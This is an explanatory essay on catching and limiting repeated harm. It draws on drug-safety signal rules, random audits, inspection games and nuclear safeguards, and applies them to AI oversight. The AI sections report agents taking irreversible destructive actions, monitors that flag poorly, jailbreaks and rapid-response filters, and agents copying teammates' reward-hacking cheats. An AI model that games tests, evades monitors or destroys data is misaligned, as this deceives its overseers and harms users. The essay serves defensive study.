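Regulators who look for unknown side effects face the same trade, and one of their rules sets a minimum number of events. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked with Britain's Yellow Card database, to which people report suspected drug reactions. Their measure is:

PRR = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction / share of all drugs' reports that mention it

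They treated a drug and a reaction as a possible problem, or *signal*, only if it met three conditions:

- at least three reported cases
- a PRR of at least 2
- a chi-squared value of at least 4 (a test of whether the excess is larger than chance would usually produce)

Suppose 1% of all reports mention liver failure. A new drug has 200 reports, and six of them (3%) mention it. The PRR is therefore 3, and the excess also passes the chi-squared test. Another drug has only 20 reports, two of which mention liver failure. Its PRR is 10 and it passes the chi-squared test easily, but two cases aren't enough for a signal.

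The minimum of three events is a working convention. It matches the number in the opening example by coincidence, since a different base rate or likelihood ratio would have given another number.

Evans and colleagues tried the rule on 15 newly marketed drugs with very high numbers of reports and got 481 signals over 1996–98. Of these, 70% were known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The rule is useful for choosing what to investigate, but a signal doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction.

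According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), thresholds that are too low give reviewers more signals than they can handle, with more of them false, while thresholds that are too high cause real reactions to be detected late or missed. Under the guideline, requiring more reports is a better way to limit false signals than requiring a higher ratio, because a drug can cause real harm while raising the risk only modestly. One version of the rule in the agency's catalogue of studies keeps the three-report minimum and requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to be above 1.

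### When the sum goes wrong

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that each event is independent evidence. Three unusual purchases abroad may share an innocent cause, such as a holiday. The second and third then add almost nothing, and the probability of fraud is still nearer 2% than 67%. A similar problem applies to the death rates of Shipman's 11 innocent colleagues, since a doctor with many care-home patients will have a high death rate year after year.

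AI agents' mistakes also come in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that software engineering agents made an error in 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step, but in 40.4% of steps that followed an error. If every step had an independent 3.0% chance of error, three errors in a row would start at about one step in 37,000. With the clustering, the rate is closer to one in 200. A monitor that treated such a run as strong evidence of sabotage would mostly flag confused agents.

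A pattern split across accounts causes the opposite error, because each account gets its own sum. In the opening example, a thousand accounts with two harmful events each would reach only 17%, and none would trigger an alarm. The micropayment scheme described earlier went further and charged each victim only once.

Pooling accounts helps only if most of the accounts in the pool are harmful. In the example where half of harmful events have the feature, if one in ten events in the pool is harmful, the share of events with the feature rises only from 5% to 9.5%, and *D* falls from 0.83 to 0.017. The expected delay is then about 360 events, including 36 harmful ones, compared with 7.5 harmful events when only the thief's purchases are counted. Spiegelhalter and Best mention a related complication for monitoring doctors, a plan to register patients with a whole practice instead of one doctor.

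A new kind of harm poses a more basic problem, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without some idea of what harmful events look like. Drug regulators partly avoid this by comparing every drug with every reported reaction, so they don't have to guess which reaction a drug will cause. This requires many comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance.

### Unsafe steps in long agent runs

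The arithmetic is only as reliable as the evidence each event supplies, and for AI agents that evidence is often weak. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in three areas: 1,851 using a computer terminal, 565 fixing software, and 102 analysing biological data. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also had a correct-or-incorrect label for every step of the terminal and software runs.

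In a separate safety audit, a language model identified 65 unsafe actions. Most overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The step labels marked 54% as correct, and a simple keyword scan would have missed 77%. The total is uncertain because a second AI judge gave a noticeably different count.

The labels performed poorly partly because of the definition of an error. Annotators marked a step as an error if it took the agent away from solving the task, but an agent can delete someone's only copy of a file without becoming less likely to finish the task. Some runs that caused irreversible damage passed their final check, so the usual score recorded them as successes.

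The keyword figure gives a rough estimate of *k*. Suppose the scan matched 23% of unsafe actions and an assumed 1% of ordinary steps. *D* would be about 0.53, so a CUSUM with the threshold of 6.21 would raise the alarm after about 12 unsafe actions. If the 75% figure held, about nine of those would be irreversible.

AI judges that read the whole run don't necessarily supply much more evidence. On a set of 600 software runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of those that contained a mistake, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of those that didn't, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The ratio for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.9. It raised fewer false alarms, but it missed two-thirds of the faulty runs. With a base rate of 1 in 500 and a ratio of 1.5, it would take 16 flagged runs in a row to make a harmful pattern more likely than not. Newer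 models may do better, and a small model that the researchers trained specifically to find first mistakes found them better than the larger general-purpose models did.

An agent's awareness of its mistake was also a poor safeguard. The researchers counted a run as recovered if the agent solved the task despite its first mistake. In software work, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In terminal work, they recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed it and 16% of the runs where they didn't.

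Combining the two areas would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed more often in terminal work, where recovery was rare. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the areas to feedback. A failing software test shows the agent that something is wrong and a passing one confirms the repair, while the terminal tasks offered less such feedback. They describe the result as preliminary because the samples were small. It also concerns finishing the task, so it doesn't measure how often agents repaired the damage they had done.

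### Misuse that no single conversation shows

Some harmful patterns can be detected only from how the events fit together, because the individual events carry no evidence of harm. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues on Anthropic's safeguards team, gives the example of a user who asks the company's model, Claude, to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. If the request is equally common in both cases, its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying the ratios for a thousand such requests still gives 1.

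Most monitoring software can't see this, because it scores each interaction separately and then adds up the scores. Anthropic's method works in two stages:

1. A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, including what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.
2. A language model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and describes the overall pattern. It also rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions, so that a human reviewer can check them.

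The second stage judges the whole collection instead of adding up separate scores. This also helps with harms that nobody has listed in advance, because the model is instructed to flag anything overtly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover.

Human raters found 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the second-stage summaries is harder to measure. The method can also miss a harmful pattern when someone spreads the work over many accounts, because each summary then covers only a fragment. Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups similar interactions from many users and can reveal such a pattern.

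*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes investigations in which Anthropic used both systems along with ordinary classifiers. One customer was selling political influence and had Claude decide when more than 100 fake social media accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. A single decision to like a post looks like ordinary activity. By the time Anthropic identified the operation and banned the customer, the fake accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones.

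## How far does a limited audit budget go against a repeat offender?

A careful human review usually gives stronger evidence than a software score, but reviewers have limited time. The *audit budget* is the number of events they can examine in a given period, such as the 100 cards a day in the fraud experiment described earlier.

Banks spend their audit budget on the payments that look most suspicious, which works badly when harmful events look ordinary. Choosing events at random instead gives a harmful event the same chance of review however innocent it looks.

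### Random audits

Suppose a company receives 2,000 expense claims a month and checks 100 of them, chosen at random, before paying. One employee starts filing false claims. Assume for now that a check always exposes a false claim and that the employee can't file again once caught.

Each claim has a probability *p* of 5% of being checked, so the first false claim succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, or 95%. On average, the employee files 1/*p* = 20 false claims before reviewers check one. That last claim fails, which leaves an average number of successes of:

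(1 − p) / p = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

| Share of claims checked | Chance that the first false claim succeeds | Average successes before a check | Chance of at least ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 19 | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 | Practically zero |

Random audits limit repeat offenses but give little protection against a single one. Raising the share of claims audited from 5% to 20% prevents 15 of the 19 successes, yet the first false claim still has an 80% chance of getting through. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would have to check 1,900 claims a month. Work on reviewing AI systems' actions with a limited budget faces the same problem. Sampling suits low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little harm, but it offers little where a single act can do serious harm.

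The number of false claims that get through also varies widely by chance. At a 5% audit rate, about half of dishonest employees would get no more than 13 through, but one in twenty would get at least 58. If the company checks claims only after paying them, it also pays the one that exposes the employee, so the average is 20 instead of 19, or $1,600 at $80 a claim.

A small audit budget can still deter a first false claim. If a claim has probability *p* of being audited, a false one has an expected gain of (1 − *p*) times the reward, minus *p* times the penalty. It stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p* times the reward. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty for an $80 claim has to be more than 19 × $80 = $1,520. Losing a job costs most people more than that, so the audits may deter most employees. They won't deter someone who is about to leave the country or who doesn't know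 about the audits.

### Inspection games

An offender who can watch the reviewers may do better than the table indicates. If the reviewers always check claims at the start of the month, the offender will submit false ones at the end. *Inspection games* are mathematical models of this contest between an inspector with limited resources and a violator who responds to the inspections.

The subject began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a series of items or events. They might be items from an assembly line, under a treaty limiting military production, or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. Dresher solved the game for a violator who plans a single violation and for one who plans as many as possible. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*,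 solved it for any number in between, and allowed some violations to be worth more than others. The rules are:

- The game lasts *n* periods, and the inspector can inspect in *m* of them.
- The violator plans up to *k* violations, with at most one in each period.
- Each success earns a reward, which the violator keeps even if a later violation fails.
- An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The game then ends, and the violator pays a penalty of *b* times the reward which that violation would have earned.
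- The violator sees every inspection. The inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting while it happens.

This example has ten periods, two inspections, and one planned violation with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. Each side has two choices in the first period. The table gives the violator's payoff for each combination of choices, and the inspector loses whatever the violator gains.

| | Violator waits | Violator acts |
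|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | 0.80 (nine periods and one inspection remain) | −1 (the game ends) |
| Inspector holds back | 0.61 (nine periods and two inspections remain) | 1 (the violation succeeds) |

The figures for waiting are the violator's expected earnings from the rest of the game. If the violator planned more violations, the bottom-right cell would also include the expected earnings from those.

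Neither side should be predictable, because every combination of certain choices gives one side a reason to switch. If the inspector were certain to inspect, the violator would wait and then face only one inspection over the next nine periods. If the violator were certain to wait, the inspector would save the inspection. If the inspector were certain not to inspect, the violator would act, and an inspector who expected that would inspect.

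Each side's best plan is to choose at random. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 10/56, or about 18%. The violator then expects 0.64 whether it acts or waits, so it can't exploit the inspector's plan. The violator should act with a probability of about 9%, which makes inspecting and not inspecting in the first period equally good for the inspector.

The inspector's odds depend only on the penalty factor and on how many periods and inspections remain. They don't depend on how many violations the other side has planned or already carried out, which matters in practice because the inspector can't know either number.

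### What the violator can expect to gain

With the rewards numbered in the order in which the violator earns them, von Stengel's formula for the whole game is:

violator's expected payoff = t / s

t = r₁ × C(n − 1, m) + r₂ × C(n − 2, m) + … + r_k × C(n − k, m)

s = C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m − 1) + … + C(n, m)

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the first success, *r*₂ the reward for the second, and so on. C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* periods out of *n*, so C(*n* − 1, *m*) is the number of inspection schedules that leave the first period uninspected, and C(*n* − 5, *m*) is the number that leave the first five uninspected. A larger penalty raises *s*, which lowers the payoff.

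For ten periods, two inspections and a penalty factor of 1, *s* is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. The next table compares three kinds of harm, each with a total reward of 1, which the violator receives all at once after one, three or five successes.

| Successes needed | t | Payoff with a penalty factor of 1 | Payoff with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 36/56 = 0.64 | 36/45 = 0.80 |
| Three | 21 | 21/56 = 0.38 | 21/45 = 0.47 |
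| Five | 10 | 10/56 = 0.18 | 10/45 = 0.22 |

The same two inspections are much more effective against a harm that requires five successes. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the greatest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb.

Each figure with a penalty is a payoff, the chance of earning 1 minus the chance of losing 1, so 0.64 doesn't mean that the violation succeeds 64% of the time. Without a penalty nothing is subtracted, so the figures in the last column equal the chance of earning the reward.

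This version of the game also has no penalty for getting caught before the rewarded violation. The penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, and the first four thefts in a series of five have no reward, so an inspection during one of them only ends the game. If the early thefts carried a penalty too, the payoffs for three and five successes would be even lower. Von Stengel keeps the penalty proportional because, as he proves, the inspector's best odds would otherwise depend on the number of violations still to come.

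The formula also covers a violator who earns 1 from every success. If there is no penalty and the violator offends as often as possible, it averages 120/45, or 2.7, successes. Ten independent 20% chances of inspection would use the same budget on average but allow an average of 3.6 successes, partly because 11% of the time they would produce no inspections. Guaranteeing the number of inspections therefore works better against repeated violations. Against a single violation with no penalty, the two methods work equally well, because the violation succeeds 80% of the time under either.

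### Committing to a schedule

The analysis so far has treated one side's loss as the other's gain. But real inspectors usually prefer no violation to one they catch, because a caught violation means that inspections failed to deter it. In the 1960s, the game theorist Michael Maschler pointed out that such an inspector can gain by committing to a random schedule in advance, and von Stengel extends this result to repeated violations.

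The inspector might use a roulette wheel to decide, in each period, whether to inspect. The violator knows the odds but not the result of the next spin. Suppose the odds are those from the earlier game, which make violating and waiting equally attractive. If the inspector then raises the chance of inspection slightly, waiting becomes the better choice, and the violator obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

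A promise to use those odds wouldn't achieve this. The inspector has to be bound by the wheel's result, because an inspector who was free to ignore it would be tempted to save the inspection once the violator had decided to behave, and the violator would know that.

Suppose an inspector considers a caught violation half as bad as an uncaught one. In the game with ten periods, two inspections and one planned violation, von Stengel's formulas give the inspector an expected loss of 0.89 without commitment and 0.64 with it, a 28% reduction. The violator's payoff is 0.64 in both cases.

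Commitment doesn't protect the periods after the last inspection, because the violator can count inspections and acts as soon as the budget runs out. In this example, the budget runs out before the final period 64% of the time. If the violator couldn't tell how many inspections remained, two inspections on random dates would catch a single violation 20% of the time, whenever it came, and the violator's payoff would be 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Keeping the remaining budget secret therefore helps the inspector, though not by much here.

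### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that an inspection always detects a violation. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyse a one-period game in which it may not. The inspector has to inspect often enough that a violation doesn't pay, which requires a probability of:

q = l / (λ(l + f))

Here *l* is the profit from a violation that escapes, *f* is the fine, and λ is the chance that an inspection catches a violation. With a profit of $100 and a fine of $400, the inspector must inspect 20% of the time if inspections are perfect, and 40% if they catch only half of violations. A higher fine reduces the number of inspections needed.

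Imperfect reviews weaken the expense audit in the same way. If reviewers recognise only half of the false claims they check, a 5% audit catches 2.5% of all false claims, and the average number that succeed before the first is caught rises from 19 to 39.

That figure is too optimistic if the misses aren't independent. Reviewers may always recognise one kind of forged receipt and never recognise another. An employee who uses the second kind can keep submitting them indefinitely, and checking more claims won't help. Random selection can pick events that look ordinary, but the reviewer still has to recognise the harm when checking them.

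Another assumption is that a violator stops when caught. In von Stengel's game, play ends at the first detection, which he considers realistic where a known violator is watched much more closely. Some earlier inspection games let play continue after a detection. At a 5% audit rate, a fraudster who loses an account and opens a new one will succeed another 19 times on average before being caught again. Slow enforcement has a similar effect, since further instances succeed between detection and response.

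The model also treats all periods alike, apart from the rewards for successive violations. In practice, some events offer far more opportunity for harm, and reviewers who can identify them in advance should check them more often. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 monthly expense claims are for more than $10,000. The company could check all 50 and spend the other half of its budget on the remaining 1,950. No large false claim would get through if the checks were reliable, but the average number of small false claims that succeed would double, from 19 to 38.

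This is probably the best use of a limited budget when a single act can do great damage. But it depends on recognising dangerous acts before they happen, and an employee could respond by splitting a large claim into several small ones.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, whether in a single act or a long series of them. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

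A country could take a significant quantity in a single action, called an *abrupt diversion*, or in small amounts over one accounting period, called a *protracted diversion*.

The number of containers that the country has to tamper with determines how many the inspectors have to check. The IAEA's basic formula for the sample size is:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

*N* is the number of containers and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. *D* is the smallest number of containers that the country would have to empty to obtain the amount in question. For a store of 100 equal containers of plutonium and a 90% chance of detection (β = 0.1), the formula gives:

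| Plutonium in each container | Containers emptied to obtain 8 kg | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 90 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 69 |
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 21 |
| 0.16 kg | 50 | 5 |

Inspectors have to check nearly every container if one holds enough for a bomb, but checking five is enough if the country needs 50. The arithmetic is much the same as for expense claims, except that the harm here is the total amount taken, so inspectors can calculate how many acts it would take to reach the amount that matters.

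The glossary lists 90%, 50% and 20% as common levels for the chance of detection. Checking 20 of the 100 containers would meet the 20% level even if each held 8 kg, but a country that emptied one would escape detection 80% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors' measurements are accurate. A country could take a little from every container instead of emptying a few. Every container in the sample would then be missing some material, but the inspectors would need very precise measurements to notice. The IAEA's definition of *detection probability* therefore combines the chance that the sample includes a container with missing material and the chance that the measurement reveals the loss.

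Measurement error can also hide a protracted diversion of nuclear material in a plant's accounts. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the measured stock never exactly matches the records. Suppose the yearly discrepancy has a standard deviation of 4 kg, and inspectors investigate only when it exceeds three standard deviations, or 12 kg. The plant could lose 8 kg of plutonium in small amounts without crossing that threshold. A long series of small thefts gives inspectors more chances to catch one, but each theft may leave less evidence.

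### How often the inspectors come

Sampling more containers doesn't help if the inspectors arrive after the material has become part of a weapon. The IAEA therefore estimates *conversion times*, the time it would take to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets *timeliness goals*, target times for detecting an abrupt diversion, and says detection times should roughly match the conversion times.

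| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply to countries where the agency hasn't been able to conclude that there is no undeclared nuclear material. It may allow more time in countries where it has reached that conclusion.

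For the most dangerous material, monthly inspections are too far apart to reliably catch a diversion before the bomb parts are made. A country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the next inspection. This is a worst case, because the estimate assumes that the country has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts. It also leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Still, an inspection that meets the one-month goal could come too late to prevent the first bomb, and its main value would then be to deter the attempt.

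Unpredictable inspections are harder to plan around. Routine inspections normally require at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but the agency may carry out some without notice on randomly chosen dates. At plants that make nuclear fuel, operators submit operating data almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at random and at short notice. The agreements also limit the audit budget by requiring the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective and allowing at most one a year at sites with very little nuclear material.

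Even a perfect schedule covers only the places that inspectors know about. In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries that had agreed to full safeguards. It responded by giving more attention to each country's nuclear activities as a whole, and a 1997 model agreement extended its legal powers. Dresher had anticipated a related problem in his memorandum, that a violator might tamper with the set of items the inspector samples from.

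Inspectors also need access. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and that the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, the United States joined in later, and the inspection never took place. By November 2026, Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA didn't know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

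Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. About 42 kg of uranium at that enrichment contains a significant quantity. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports that the agency has been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for more than a year. Without access, inspections have no chance of catching a diversion at the closed sites, whether Iran took the material all at once or a little at a time, though the lack of access doesn't show that Iran has diverted anything.

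## What limits the damage between a first success and the moment it is stopped?

When detection comes late, the damage depends on the limits that someone set beforehand and on how fast people can act afterwards.

In the loss formula from the card example, L = h(k + rd), reducing the harm per instance (*h*) shrinks the whole loss, while reducing the rate (*r*) or the response delay (*d*) shrinks only the part that comes after the alarm.

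In the earlier example, a thousand faulty agents each did $80 of harm a minute for half an hour, which came to $2.4 million. Cutting any one of *h*, *r* or *d* to a tenth would reduce the loss to about $240,000. Because the terms multiply, cutting all three to a tenth would reduce it to about $2,400. Several mediocre controls can therefore reduce the loss more than one very good one, as long as they don't all fail together.

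### Making each instance smaller

The simplest way to reduce *h* is a cap. EU payment rules allow contactless payments without a PIN only up to €50 each, and the bank has to ask for the PIN again after about €150 in total or five payments in a row. A thief who finds a card can therefore take at most about €250 this way. The second cap limits the total even if the owner never notices, which a faster response can't do.

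Caps work less well when the system can't measure the harm. A company can limit an agent to $50 per purchase, but a limit of one deleted file an hour offers little protection if that file is the only copy of the accounts.

Limited permissions reduce the damage by restricting what one account can reach. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls access to its models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company's most powerful cloud accounts also require a new login every hour, according to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, so stolen credentials should stop working soon even if nobody notices the theft.

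A third option is to make actions reversible. If an agent can only move files to a recycle bin, someone can restore a wrongly deleted file in a few minutes. But undoing harm usually takes more than reversing one action, and an agent could do some of that work itself.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, study *harm recovery* by agents that operate a desktop computer. They define it as getting from a state in which harm has occurred to a safe state, in which the agent has repaired or reduced the harm wherever possible. An agent can usually do this in several ways. After installing a malicious update, for example, it could cut the network connection, which is quick, or wipe the disk and reinstall everything, which is thorough but may destroy other files.

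The researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare written recovery plans and explain their choices. They summarized the explanations as eight criteria, including speed, thoroughness and avoiding new harm. Annotators then judged 1,130 pairs of plans and tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But two people judging the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

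Li and colleagues trained a small language model on these judgments. They tested it on 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop, such as dealing with exposed personal data, lost files or malicious programs, with a limit of either 15 or 50 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each problem, the small model picked one, and Claude carried it out. Human judges compared the results with those of Claude working alone. From their choices, the researchers estimate that people would prefer the version with the small model 67% of the time. When GPT-4.1 picked the plan using the eight criteria, the estimate was 61%.

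These percentages measure which recovery people preferred, not how much harm either version undid. In one task, the agent has posted sensitive employee data in a public channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, and posts the file in the right place, but it can't make anyone forget what they have already read. The agents also began each task knowing that something had gone wrong, which agents in real use often don't know. Rahman and colleagues found that an agent that notices a mistake may still fail to recover from it. Li and colleagues warn that companies that expect to clean up afterwards may spend less on prevention.

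### Slowing the series down

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. If a thief can copy them in one quick step, a response that starts after the alarm will be too late, as it was for the deleted database.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. The weights take up several terabytes, so stealing them under a low limit would take a long time. In its announcement, Anthropic says that such limits "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". Unusual outbound traffic can set off an alarm during the theft, and security systems can then block the rest of the transfer.

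The table shows the effect for a two-terabyte model, with limits chosen for illustration. The last column assumes that someone stops the transfer 12 hours after it starts.

| Outbound data available to the thief | Time to copy the weights | Share copied in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All |
| 1 terabyte a day | 2 days | 25% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 2.5% |
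| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 0.25% |

This resembles von Stengel's example of a thief who needs enough nuclear material for a bomb. An incomplete set of weights is presumably worth little, so an alarm at almost any point during the transfer would be early enough. An alarm after the transfer is complete would be too late to recover the weights.

The limit on outgoing data can't be zero, because a company that serves customers has to send data out. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower the rate over time until undetected theft became very difficult. Its February 2026 report still lists government-backed attackers and insiders with access to the weights as threats its protections weren't built to withstand.

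*Staged release* slows harm by limiting how many people can use a new system at first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws, according to Verma and Tkeshelashvili's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that summer because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

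Releasing a system to a small group first limits the damage, but it also makes a rare harm less likely to appear at that stage. Suppose one session in 100,000 goes badly wrong. A trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including one, while a release of a million sessions will average ten. A first stage without such a failure is therefore weak evidence that the next stage will be safe, and even weaker if the first users are unusually trustworthy.

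A *holding period* delays the effect of an act instead of the act itself. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That gives an investigator plenty of time to phone the customer. If the bank confirms its suspicion before the money leaves, the scammer gets nothing, so there is no first success.

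A holding period would also have halved the loss in the Federal Reserve's example of bust-out fraud, in which the lender restored the credit line before the repayment had cleared. But holding periods make honest customers wait too, which is presumably why British banks need a reason to suspect fraud before they can use the extra time.

### Learning from one example

People respond faster to an alarm when they have decided in advance what to do. For language models, the best-studied example is the response to *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to produce harmful answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Developers had tried to build models that resist every jailbreak, but attackers sometimes broke the new defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some first attempts will succeed and concentrating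 on stopping the repeats.

Their benchmark covers six jailbreaking strategies and works as follows:

1. The defender sees one or more successful examples of each strategy.
2. The defender updates the model's protection.
3. The researchers measure how often new attacks succeed, both with the same strategy and with an altered version of it.
4. They also measure how often the protected model refuses harmless requests.

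One example isn't enough to train a good filter, so the researchers had a language model summarise how the example worked and write similar attacks about other harmful subjects, about 1,000 per strategy. The best of their five methods trained a filter to tell these attacks from harmless requests.

After just one observed example per strategy, this method cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of unfamiliar ones more than 15-fold, averaged over three models. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the reduction came from the generated examples. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the filter trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it had all the generated ones.

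"Unfamiliar" here means an altered version of a strategy the defender has already seen, so the first user of an entirely new strategy may still succeed. Someone who keeps trying may also succeed despite a 15-fold reduction. If their attempts always used to work, they would now need about 15 per success, assuming each attempt has an independent chance, and software can make 15 attempts quickly.

Peng and colleagues say that rapid response also depends on the developer quickly discovering and fixing the jailbreak, and being able to tolerate the failures in between. They say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could directly cause substantial harm.

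Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with filters to block help with biological weapons. It aimed to strengthen the filters against each new jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on the threat.

According to its risk report, Anthropic had by February 2026 fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks it had learned about from outside testers and its bug bounty programme, though the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. It had also given lower priority to searching stored conversations for jailbreaks, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. But it knew of no highly effective jailbreak that had been publicly available in the previous six months or more. It had earlier forecast that one would be available on up to one day in every five to ten.

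Filters in place before an attack have also improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Skilled testers can still find jailbreaks much faster than developers fix them. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took less than six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many requests. If attackers took six hours to find each new jailbreak and the developer took a week to fix it, the model would be exposed about 97% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because few attackers are as skilled as the institute's testers, and a fix for one jailbreak may also block others.

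Anthropic argues that some delay is tolerable because it expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A fix that arrives after a week could then interrupt the project. The company concedes that it would be less confident in its safeguards if someone could get a complete plan in one session and follow it without further help. In that case, *h* in the formula would be much larger for the first success.

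A developer also can't learn from a first case it never records. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that a setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging of flagged conversations for about 50,000 contractors. Those contractors produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Finding any misuse in those exchanges meant going back to the raw transcripts.

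### When the first instance spreads

So far, stopping the source of a harm has also stopped the series. But AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, so other agents can copy the first harmful act. The rate *r* then grows during the response delay, even if someone has already dealt with the first agent.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the designs and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were told not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when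 it worked alone.

Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The table gives the share of agents that cheated, grouped by what the record contained. The rows come from several experiments, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
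| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, Vaid changed only the label on an identical cheat, and most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected.

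The alarm came immediately, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, so a rejection doesn't end the response delay. Removing the code from the record might work better, and Vaid suggests testing that.

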